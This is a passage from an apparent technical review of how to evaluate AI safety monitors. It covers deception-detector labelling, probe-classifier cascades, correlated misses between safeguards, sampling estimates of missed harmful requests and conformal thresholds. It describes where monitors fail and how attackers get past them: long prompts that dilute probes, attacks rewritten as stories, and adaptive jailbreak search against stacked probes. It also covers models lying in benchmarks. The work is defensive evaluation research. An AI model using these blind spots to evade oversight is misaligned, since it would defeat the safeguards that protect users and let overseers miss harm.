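Measuring recall requires knowing which answers are lies. A reviewer can usually identify a harmful request by reading the text, but identifying a lie also requires knowing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three ways this can go wrong.

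A model may give a misleading answer by reflex, much as a stick insect deceives birds without intending to. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To show that it deceives strategically, researchers would have to change the information it has about the listener and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

The model may also be playing a role. One MASK scenario casts it as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility beneath the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene like one from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

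Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. This difficulty disappeared when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. In the first case, "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake, but a benchmark that compares the statement with what Gemini normally says would label it a lie.

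Even labels based on plain facts can be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one *Liars' Bench* dataset, in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the checker disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker can be wrong too, but if 34 of 100 labelled lies were really honest answers, a perfect detector would flag only the other 66 and appear to have a recall of 66%.

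Hollinsworth and colleagues look for known falsehoods, so they must establish what the model believes but don't have to prove an intention. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation itself states the fact, the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie, or its training could only have succeeded if it had learned the fact. The first is the most secure, and nearly all their training data relies on it or on well-known facts. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changing beliefs remain problems for the other two kinds.

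Researchers can also label lies using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which this reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. On those lies, a language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe, partly because the test excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues warn that if researchers instead label such lies honest, a probe that catches one will appear to have raised a false alarm.

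Cooney and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need other evidence of the lie, such as the model's reasoning, its behaviour or its answers in another setting. Every recall figure for deception therefore covers only lies that researchers can already expose by some other method, and probes may do worse on the rest.

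## Whether a second monitor catches what the first one misses

A gap in one monitor matters less if another monitor covers it. Companies combine monitors in two main ways. In a cascade, a probe that needs little compute scores every case, and its scores determine which ones a larger model checks. In a parallel set, several monitors score every case and any of them can flag it. A cascade still has a silent coverage gap if the probe scores some kind of harmful case too low for it to reach the larger model, and a parallel set has one if all its monitors miss the same cases.

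### The cases a cascade never passes on

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the case as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let the larger model decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the case

Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful cases, 300 score above the upper threshold, 500 fall between the two thresholds, and 200 score below the lower one. If the larger model catches 90% of the 500, the cascade catches 300 + 450 = 750, a recall of 75%. Even a perfect larger model would raise recall only to 80%, because the other 200 cases never reach it, and testing that model on its own would not reveal this limit.

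Lowering the threshold τ₁ sends more cases to the larger model, but it does not close every gap. For example, a probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the signal from a very long attack, which then scores almost the same as a harmless prompt, and no practical threshold separates the two. A service that screened prompts with such a probe would fail to send long attacks to the larger model, which could have recognised most of them.

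Lowering τ₁ also costs money:

added cost = cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the larger model

If the probe adds 0.1% to the computation and the larger model adds 100%, passing 5% of traffic to the larger model adds 5.1% in total. In their 2025 work on monitors that need little computation, Cunningham and colleagues tested a simpler cascade, which treats any case below a single threshold as harmless. Putting a probe first reduced the computation needed to detect requests about biological weapons more than tenfold, with no significant loss of performance on held-out prompts.

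Sometimes the cascade did slightly better than the larger classifier alone. At a given threshold, putting a probe in front of the classifier can only reduce the number of prompts flagged, but removing false alarms lets the developer lower the threshold. Suppose the larger classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 100 harmless ones, and the probe screens out 1 of the 90 and 60 of the 100. The developer can then lower the classifier's threshold until the cascade again raises 100 false alarms, and it may catch more than 90 harmful prompts. This works only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes on harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gain may disappear under attack, because an attacker only has to find prompts that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

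### Joining a probe and a classifier at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a combined system in use. It describes how Anthropic screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The monitors read the user's prompt together with the model's answer as the model writes it.

An earlier version used two separate language models in a cascade. The smaller model passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one but accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it read everything. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removes most of that cost.

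To see whether a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 was good enough, the researchers compared it with two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The classifiers were a "small" one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an "extra-small" one about a third of its size. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the extra-small classifier and nearly as few as the small one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

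They then combined monitors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits, the scores before σ maps them to the range from 0 to 1. They set each combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat as well. The probe and the small classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone, while the two classifiers together improved only modestly on their individual results. The researchers chose the weights on the test set itself, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

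Averaging two monitors' scores can catch an attack that both miss individually. Suppose each monitor alone needs a threshold of 4 to keep false alarms down. Harmless cases rarely score high on both, so the average might need a threshold of only 3. An attack that scores 3.5 on both monitors would then trigger an alarm, though neither monitor would have caught it alone. But an attack that scores 5 on one and −1 on the other averages 2 and gets through, even though the first monitor alone would have caught it.

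To explain why the probe added more than another classifier did, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the jailbreak attempts. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two classifiers. They conclude that a probe and a classifier make more independent errors than two classifiers do. This evidence is indirect because the correlation covers all 7,000 attempts, while a monitor that misses 1.4% of them fails on only about 100. Two monitors could rank the other attempts differently and still miss the same 100. The combination's lower attack success rate is better evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks.

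In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe therefore affects the result twice, because it determines what the classifier sees and then contributes more than half of the weight. In a month of trial use on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads everything.

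Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on this system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found five in 569,000 attempts on the two-classifier cascade. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, so the result shows that this system held up about as well with much less compute, but not that the probe made it safer. The live-traffic figures are the shares of exchanges escalated and flagged, not recall, so they don't measure how many harmful exchanges were among the 94.5% that only the probe scored.

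### Cascades for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the text of prompts whose probe scores were inconclusive. The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

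The test error is a weighted average, so it doesn't show how well the cascade catches a particular kind of attack. On attacks rewritten as stories, for example, the probe alone missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Flash would catch many of the stories that the probe missed if most of them scored between the two thresholds, but none if they all scored below the lower one.

The method for choosing thresholds has a similar weakness. It starts by sending every case to the larger model, then returns cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning where this adds the least error per call saved. Attacks of a kind missing from the data add no measured error, so the method can choose thresholds that keep them from reaching the larger model.

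### The arithmetic of shared misses

In a parallel set, a harmful case gets through only if every monitor misses it. Suppose monitor A misses 20% of harmful cases and monitor B misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. If A also misses everything that B misses, both miss 10%, and adding A to B achieves nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

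joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. It rises from 2% with no correlation to 5% at a correlation of 0.25, and reaches its maximum of 10% at a correlation of 0.67.

Two monitors with unrelated designs can still have correlated misses if some kinds of input are hard for both. In this invented example, the misses are independent within each kind of request.

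| Form of request | Requests | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 120 | 40 | 5 |
| Rare | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 53 |

Together the monitors miss 5.3% of all requests and nearly half of the rare ones. A developer who multiplied their overall miss rates would expect them to miss only 2% of all requests. Almost all of the misses are in one subgroup.

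Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect miss the same ones. One monitor was a set of 174 text-matching rules and the others were language models acting as judges, so none were activation monitors. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

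A monitor's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it added to other monitors. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A probe reads activations and a text classifier reads text, but both usually learn from labelled text, so it isn't obvious whether combining them is more like combining a judge with a rule set or combining two judges.

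### Seven monitors on reworded requests

Karne tested combinations of the seven monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answers only in softer wording. The best pair, which flagged a request when either monitor did, caught eight more requests than the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, at the same false positive rate. With each monitor set to a 1% false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 requests and the pair missed 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was also allowed to flag 1.8% of harmless prompts, it missed 116 requests.

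For a stricter comparison, Karne raised both thresholds until each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in total. The table shows how many requests each pair let through, for five of the 21 pairs. The "average" column uses the mean of the two monitors' scores, each first converted to a rank among harmless prompts.

| Pair | Better one alone | Either flags | Either flags, if independent | Average |
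|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| Attention probe, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 201 | 203 | 192 |
| Llama Guard 3, gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 216 | 216 | 305 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3Guard | 245 | 274 | 269 | 225 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 259 | 276 | 261 | 232 |

No pair of monitors let through fewer requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which let through 153, even though a flag from either monitor in the pair was enough to catch a request. Combining all seven monitors in the same way let through 184. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

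Overlapping misses are only part of the explanation, because most of the excesses over the independence prediction are small. Even if misses were independent, the best pair would have let through 149 requests, hardly fewer than the best single monitor. The shared limit on false alarms matters at least as much, because each monitor must use a stricter threshold to leave room for the other's false alarms and therefore catches less. The independence prediction is also calculated from the monitors' high miss rates on these 344 requests, which already reflect much of their shared dependence on explicit wording.

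Averaging did better for some pairs and much worse for others. Only WildGuard averaged with gpt-oss-safeguard beat the best single monitor overall, letting through 133. Gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153 alone but 305 when averaged with Llama Guard 3, because Llama Guard 3's low scores cancelled its high ones. When two monitors were about equally good, their average often beat both. For example, the linear probe and Qwen3Guard let through 270 and 245 separately, but 225 when averaged. A developer with only those two would gain from combining them, but would gain more from replacing both with gpt-oss-safeguard.

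### Why the results differ

Karne concludes that stacking monitors helps little, while Cunningham and colleagues found that it helped a great deal. Both held false alarms fixed, so the disagreement doesn't come from one study ignoring them. Several other differences between the studies can explain it.

Anthropic's monitors read the answer as well as the request, so they can still catch a softly worded or disguised request if the answer is plainly dangerous. Karne's monitors read only the request, and they were tested on requests whose wording weakens the signal they all use. Anthropic's probe and classifiers also specialised in one area of harm and were trained on the same kind of data, whereas Karne combined general monitors of very uneven quality. Averaging works best when neither monitor is much worse than the other.

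The claims are also about different things. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's ranking differs more from a classifier's than another classifier's does, but the probe and the classifier could still miss many of the same cases. They compared each combination with the monitors in it, and some of Karne's pairs also improve by that standard. Karne's main comparison is with the best of all seven monitors, which is the right comparison for a developer who can choose any of them.

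Neither study settles what happens when an attacker adapts to the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak, using a program that searched for prompts to defeat them. When the program attacked two linear probes together, they let through 75% of attacks. The better probe alone let through 73%, so the pair was no better than one probe. The rate predicted for the pair by combining results from separate attacks on each probe was 67%. These were simple probes on a weak model, but the experiment shows that separate tests can make a combination look safer than it is.

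### What an evaluator should report

When monitors run in parallel, the most useful figure is the number of harmful cases in each subgroup that all of them miss, counted on the same inputs at the thresholds in use. An evaluator should report the false positive rate of the whole set and compare the set with the best single monitor at that same rate. For a cascade, the evaluator should also report the share of each subgroup that scores below the lower threshold, because improving the larger model cannot recover those cases.

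A correlation between misses is harder to interpret, because it can arise without a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs of safeguards other than the text guard, but two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get the model to answer than others. On 800 shared attack prompts, a probe on an early layer and a filter for unlikely text had a perfect correlation because neither blocked anything.

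The report should also state what counts as a catch. Some of Yang's monitors could refer an action to a human, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss. Similarly, when the probe in a cascade passes a harmful case to the larger model, the case is not caught until the larger model flags it.

All these counts require test cases that the evaluator already knows are harmful. In live traffic, nobody knows how many harmful cases both monitors missed, though the overlap between the cases they catch can help estimate that number.

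## Estimating how many harmful inputs a monitor misses

A developer can measure misses on constructed cases or on samples of real traffic. Testers know that the constructed cases are harmful because they wrote or collected them, but these cases give a miss rate only for the kinds of harm the testers thought of. Real traffic also contains other kinds, but nobody knows which unflagged requests are harmful, and finding the few harmful ones can take more than a million labels.

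### What a clean test proves

Suppose a monitor flags every harmful request in a test of 300. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%, since a clean result would be even less likely with a higher miss rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

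p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a test of 300 harmful cases with no misses bounds the miss rate at 1% with 95% confidence. If the test had only 30 cases, the monitor could still miss nearly one in ten. Gao uses the exact form of the rule for false alarms. A developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false positive rate of 5%, and the same arithmetic applies to misses on harmful cases.

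If the monitor misses one of the 300 cases, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%, and keeping the limit at 1% with one miss takes about 470 cases. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 cases.

Checking coverage requires a limit on the miss rate for each subgroup. Suppose there are 20 subgroups and the monitor misses 1% of the harmful inputs in each. It has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 test inputs from a given subgroup, but a 63% chance of doing so for at least one of the 20. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% in every subgroup, the developer can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, which leaves 0.25% each. Each subgroup then needs about 600 tests without a miss (n = ln 0.0025 ÷ ln 0.99), for a total of 12,000.

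These numbers refer to independent tests. If a tester writes ten requests and has a language model reword each one 30 times, the monitor may catch all 30 versions of a request or miss them all, so the 300 tests may provide little more information than ten. Gao had this problem with a benchmark of browser tasks, where the data for setting the threshold contained only 23 independent harmless task templates. A false positive rate of 10% required at least 29, so the procedure set no threshold.

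The labels must also be correct, which is a particular problem for deception. The limit applies to real traffic only if real requests of that kind resemble the constructed ones. It can't show how common such requests are, or whether users send harmful requests of a kind that nobody tested.

### Twenty missed requests among ten million

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 80 of them and also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, which reviewers dismiss. The other 20 harmful requests are among the about 9.9 million that the monitor did not flag.

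The easiest way to estimate the misses is to divide the number of confirmed catches by the recall from earlier tests. If that recall was 98%, there should be 80 ÷ 0.98, or about 82, harmful requests, of which the monitor missed two. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often rare failures occur, uses a correction of this kind and assumes that recall is the same on the new population. In the example, recall has fallen to 80%, but the estimate doesn't account for the drop because it uses the old recall.

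Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests avoids that assumption. One in 495,000 of them is harmful, so by the rule of three, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 3 × 495,000, or about 1.5 million labels. (The exact figure is about 1.4 million, because reviewers never draw the same request twice.)

Even this sample gives only a rough estimate. It covers 15% of the unflagged requests, so each harmful request found in it represents about 6.6 in the full set. The reviewers will find three on average, but finding one or five would not be unusual.

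| Harmful requests found in the sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 92% |
| 3 | 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 33 | 71% |

A smaller sample barely narrows the estimate of recall. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share is 0.03%, or 2,970 of the 9.9 million unflagged requests. If the monitor caught 80 harmful requests, its recall could be anywhere between 2.6% and 100%.

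A random sample represents traffic from the period it was drawn from, however the monitor works, but it may not represent later traffic. The estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly call one harmless request in 10,000 harmful, they will report about 150 false finds along with the three real ones. A second review of the reported requests can remove most of these errors. But nobody rereads the requests that reviewers called harmless, so any harmful ones among them stay uncounted and make the estimate too low.

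*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) shows that sampling on this scale is possible when a language model does the reading. Rafe and Das searched 5,018,079 police reports of Texas car crashes for mentions of a pregnant person. A simple text search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model then read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many cases the search had missed, and people checked a sample of its answers. After correcting for the errors of both the search and the model, they estimated 5,467 cases, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The true cases were about a hundred times as common as the harmful requests in the example, and a mention of pregnancy is easier to recognise than a disguised harmful request. If a language model labels the traffic for a monitor, the harmful requests that the model misses won't be counted unless people also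 check requests it called harmless.

A developer can also decide the sample size as the review proceeds. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027) describes a system that does this when it answers new searches of a text collection partly from old results. The system has a language model check a sample of the texts it rejected, then calculates a lower limit on recall. If the limit is too low, it checks more texts, and in the worst case nearly all of them. The worst case is hard to avoid when harm is rare. Even if the monitor in the example had missed nothing, proving a recall above 80% from its 80 catches would take about 1.4 million clean labels.

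### Labelling some requests more often than others

Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on the requests most likely to be harmful. In stratified sampling, they divide the traffic into groups, or strata, and sample each one separately. In importance sampling, each request has its own chance of selection, usually higher if its score is higher. Both methods correct for the uneven selection by giving each request a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection:

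estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ qᵢ over the harmful unflagged requests found

where qᵢ is the chance that request i was in the sample. A harmful request from a group sampled at 50% counts as two, and one from a group sampled at 1% counts as 100. The estimate is right on average provided that every request has a known chance above zero.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared the mean squared error of several sampling methods with that of simple random sampling on six datasets, from handwritten digits to credit defaults. An efficiency of 2 means half the mean squared error, or roughly the same error with half the labels. Combining stratification with importance sampling gave an efficiency of 1.42 on credit defaults and 8.97 on one set of digits. On a breast cancer dataset, the combination reached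 1.65, while importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, at 0.92. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination, at 3.44 against 2.20.

The classifiers in these tests made errors on 0.44% to 18.88% of cases, whereas the monitor in the example misses a harmful request once in 495,000. The best saving from the tests would cut the 1.5 million labels to about 165,000, but only if the selection favoured the missed cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro sampled more heavily where the classifier's scores suggested a mistake, such as where it was uncertain. In a silent coverage gap, the missed cases have the same low scores as ordinary harmless requests, so sampling by score would not favour them.

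Suppose reviewers can label 100,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged requests. They could spread the labels evenly, or use half on the 100,000 requests with the highest scores and half on the remaining 9.8 million. The table shows how many of the 20 missed requests they would find on average.

| Where the 20 missed requests are | Labels spread evenly | Half the labels on the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
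| Among the 100,000 highest scores | 0.2 | 10 |
| Among the other 9.8 million | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Uneven sampling finds 50 times as many of these harmful requests as even sampling if the monitor only narrowly misses them, but half as many if the monitor gives them low scores. In the low-score case, about 90% of reviews using uneven sampling would find none and estimate zero misses. Nearly all the others would find one, give it a weight of 196 and estimate 196 misses. The estimates would average 20, as they should in theory, but no single estimate would be close to that.

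Capping large weights to steady the estimate makes this worse. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the miss rate of a model that decides which posts go to human reviewers. Reviewers label the posts the model sends them and a sample of the posts it passes. Pinterest records each sampled post's chance of selection and uses it to weight the estimate, which was 13.18% for the deployed model. It also caps extreme weights. Capping does little harm if misses are common in every part of the traffic. In the earlier example, capping weights at 50 would reduce the average estimate from 20 misses to five if the monitor gave all the misses low scores.

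A safer design reserves part of the labelling for uniform sampling. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) selects texts in proportion to the square root of their score and mixes in a uniform sample. With the square root, a text that scores 0.64 is 80 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.0001, instead of 6,400 times. The uniform sample can catch a group of low-scoring true cases that importance sampling alone could miss entirely. If half of the labels are uniform, finding such a group takes at most about twice as many labels as uniform sampling alone would, so the mixture limits the damage from a silent gap but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to find it.

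Reducing the number of labels further requires information beyond the monitor's own score. If a slower text-reading model placed all 20 missed requests among the top 1% of unflagged traffic, labelling about 14,000 requests from that 1% would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only for misses that the second model detects, so reviewers still need to sample some traffic uniformly to look for the rest.

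### Estimating misses from the overlap between two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to monitors. Suppose monitor A catches 60 harmful requests, monitor B catches 50, and 40 of them are the same. B caught 40 of A's 60, or two thirds. If B also catches two thirds of all harmful requests, its 50 catches imply a total of 75:

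estimated total = A's catches × B's catches ÷ shared catches = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together the monitors caught 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different requests, and by this method an estimated five others got past both. The estimate requires reviewing only the requests the monitors flagged, so unflagged traffic doesn't need labels.

If there were really 100 harmful requests, both monitors missed 30. The table shows the true counts.

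| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A's true recall is 60% and B's is 50%. If their errors were independent, they would share 0.60 × 0.50 × 100 = 30 catches, and the formula would give the correct total of 100. They share 40 because a request that one catches is more likely to be caught by the other. In general,

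estimated total = true total × (A's recall × B's recall) ÷ share that both catch

When errors are positively correlated, both catch a larger share of harmful inputs than the product of the two recalls, so the estimate is too low. The correlation here is 0.41, lower than Alotaibi and Ahmed found for many pairs of safeguards.

A shared coverage gap can produce these numbers. Suppose 25 of the 100 requests are of a kind that neither monitor can detect. Of the other 75, A catches 80% and B catches two thirds, independently. A then catches 60, B catches 50, and both catch 40 of the same requests. The method returns 75, the number of requests that at least one monitor can detect. The other 25 don't affect the calculation. Adding a third monitor helps only if it catches some of them.

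Rafe and Das note that the assumptions which fail most often are independence between the sources and an equal chance of detection for every case. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, describe a design that guarantees independence. A simple random sample of the whole population, drawn without regard to the first source, replaces the second source. One of the estimators for this design is

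estimated total = cases that the first source found + (cases found only by the sample ÷ sampling rate)

The first source can be unrepresentative, such as a voluntary flu-testing programme. Doerfler and colleagues applied the design to breast cancer recurrence in Atlanta with a random sample of 200 patients. Recurrence is common enough for a sample of that size to be useful. Misses are much rarer for the monitor with 20 among 9.9 million requests. For that monitor, the second term is the same as the estimate from random sampling, so the design again needs about 1.5 million labels.

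Capture-recapture also requires both monitors to score the same traffic over the same period, and reviewers to judge correctly which flags are real. A high estimate of the inputs that both monitors missed is a useful warning, unless the monitors specialise in different kinds of harm, which makes the estimate too high. A low estimate is weak evidence that they missed few, because the estimate would also be low if the monitors shared a gap.

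### Guarantees from a calibration set

Instead of estimating the miss rate of an existing monitor, a developer can choose a threshold that keeps the rate below a target. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with conformal risk control. The developer scores n labelled harmful cases, the calibration set, and picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

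With 199 harmful calibration cases and a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor may miss at most nine, since (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%. The 1 is added because the monitor might also miss the next harmful case. The expected miss rate on future cases is then at most 5%, averaged over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the miss rate below the target for at least a chosen share of those sets. If that share is 95%, an exact binomial limit allows only four misses in 199 cases.

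The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because the threshold falls until the monitor flags nearly everything. Schirmer and colleagues tested it on language models' solutions to mathematics problems. The monitor had to catch wrong solutions, using another model's step-by-step ratings as the score. The miss rate stayed within the target, but low targets led to many false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies probes for models that control robots. It tests each threshold against limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections, and selects none if no threshold meets both limits.

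The guarantee covers the average over all harmful cases, not each subgroup. In the example, the nine permitted misses could all be requests in the same rare form, and the monitor could miss every request in that form. A guarantee for each subgroup requires separate calibration sets, each with the sample sizes given above.

It also assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together before choosing which to use for calibration. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists common ways this fails, such as hand-picked test cases, changes over time, and attackers who choose their inputs after seeing the calibration set. The assumption is doubtful for monitors because harmful calibration cases usually come from benchmarks or paid testers.

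After a distribution shift, a weaker limit remains. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for phishing emails, gives it for false alarms, and the same reasoning applies to misses:

miss rate after the shift ≤ original limit + size of the shift

The size of the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. Suppose 2% of the harmful calibration cases use a rare form, 20% of harmful requests in later traffic use it, and nothing else changes. The distance is 18 percentage points, which raises a 5% limit on the miss rate to 23%. If half of the later harmful requests are of a kind absent from the calibration set, the limit is at least 55%.

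A developer rarely knows the distance between the calibration set and new texts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that a developer can't certify this distance from a small sample of new texts without further assumptions about how the texts may differ. If the shift is mild, the developer can weight each calibration case by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, but this doesn't help with kinds of requests that the calibration set doesn't contain.

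In Gao's tests on AgentDojo, calibration data certified with 95% confidence that the monitor's threshold had a false positive rate of at most 8.9%. On the test data, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test data had come from the same distribution, a rate this high would occur about once in 600 tries. A similar rise in the miss rate would have gone unnoticed.

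### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some methods extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely a model is to give dangerous information in response to the worst of many thousands of queries. They measured the probability p of a harmful answer to each test query and found that the highest values of p rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In the simplest form of the pattern, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p, for the highest p, by the same factor.

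Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or two thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 3.1 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 5%, and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 13%. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

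A developer could apply this method to a monitor by counting only harmful answers that raise no alarm. The resulting forecasts are not guaranteed to hold. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study distribution shift. If a small test set happened to contain no requests from a coverage gap, the forecast would have no data about that gap to extrapolate from.

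Importance sampling is much more effective for a model's answers than for users' requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This works because the developer can generate answers at will and calculate each one's probability under both versions of the model. The method is less effective for requests because nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular one.

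The method matters for monitors because a model that usually refuses a request may occasionally answer it. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. A request that the monitor misses can therefore do harm if users send it often enough, even if the model seems to refuse it.

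Developers can also forecast a new model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations with it before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, not to changes in what users asked. A language model labelled the answers, so the forecasts leave out any misbehaviour it failed to recognise.

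OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the misses in the example are rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For behaviour this rare, the company still relies on targeted tests and on people who try to provoke the failures.

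## Testing a monitor's coverage before deployment

Before releasing a monitor, a developer can look for coverage gaps by testing it on cases known to be harmful. The order of the steps matters because early results can influence which cases and thresholds the developer chooses later. Suppose a company has a linear probe that detects harmful intent in users' requests. On new prompts from the same datasets as its training data, the probe catches 97% of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 1%.

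### From a list of harms to a table of results

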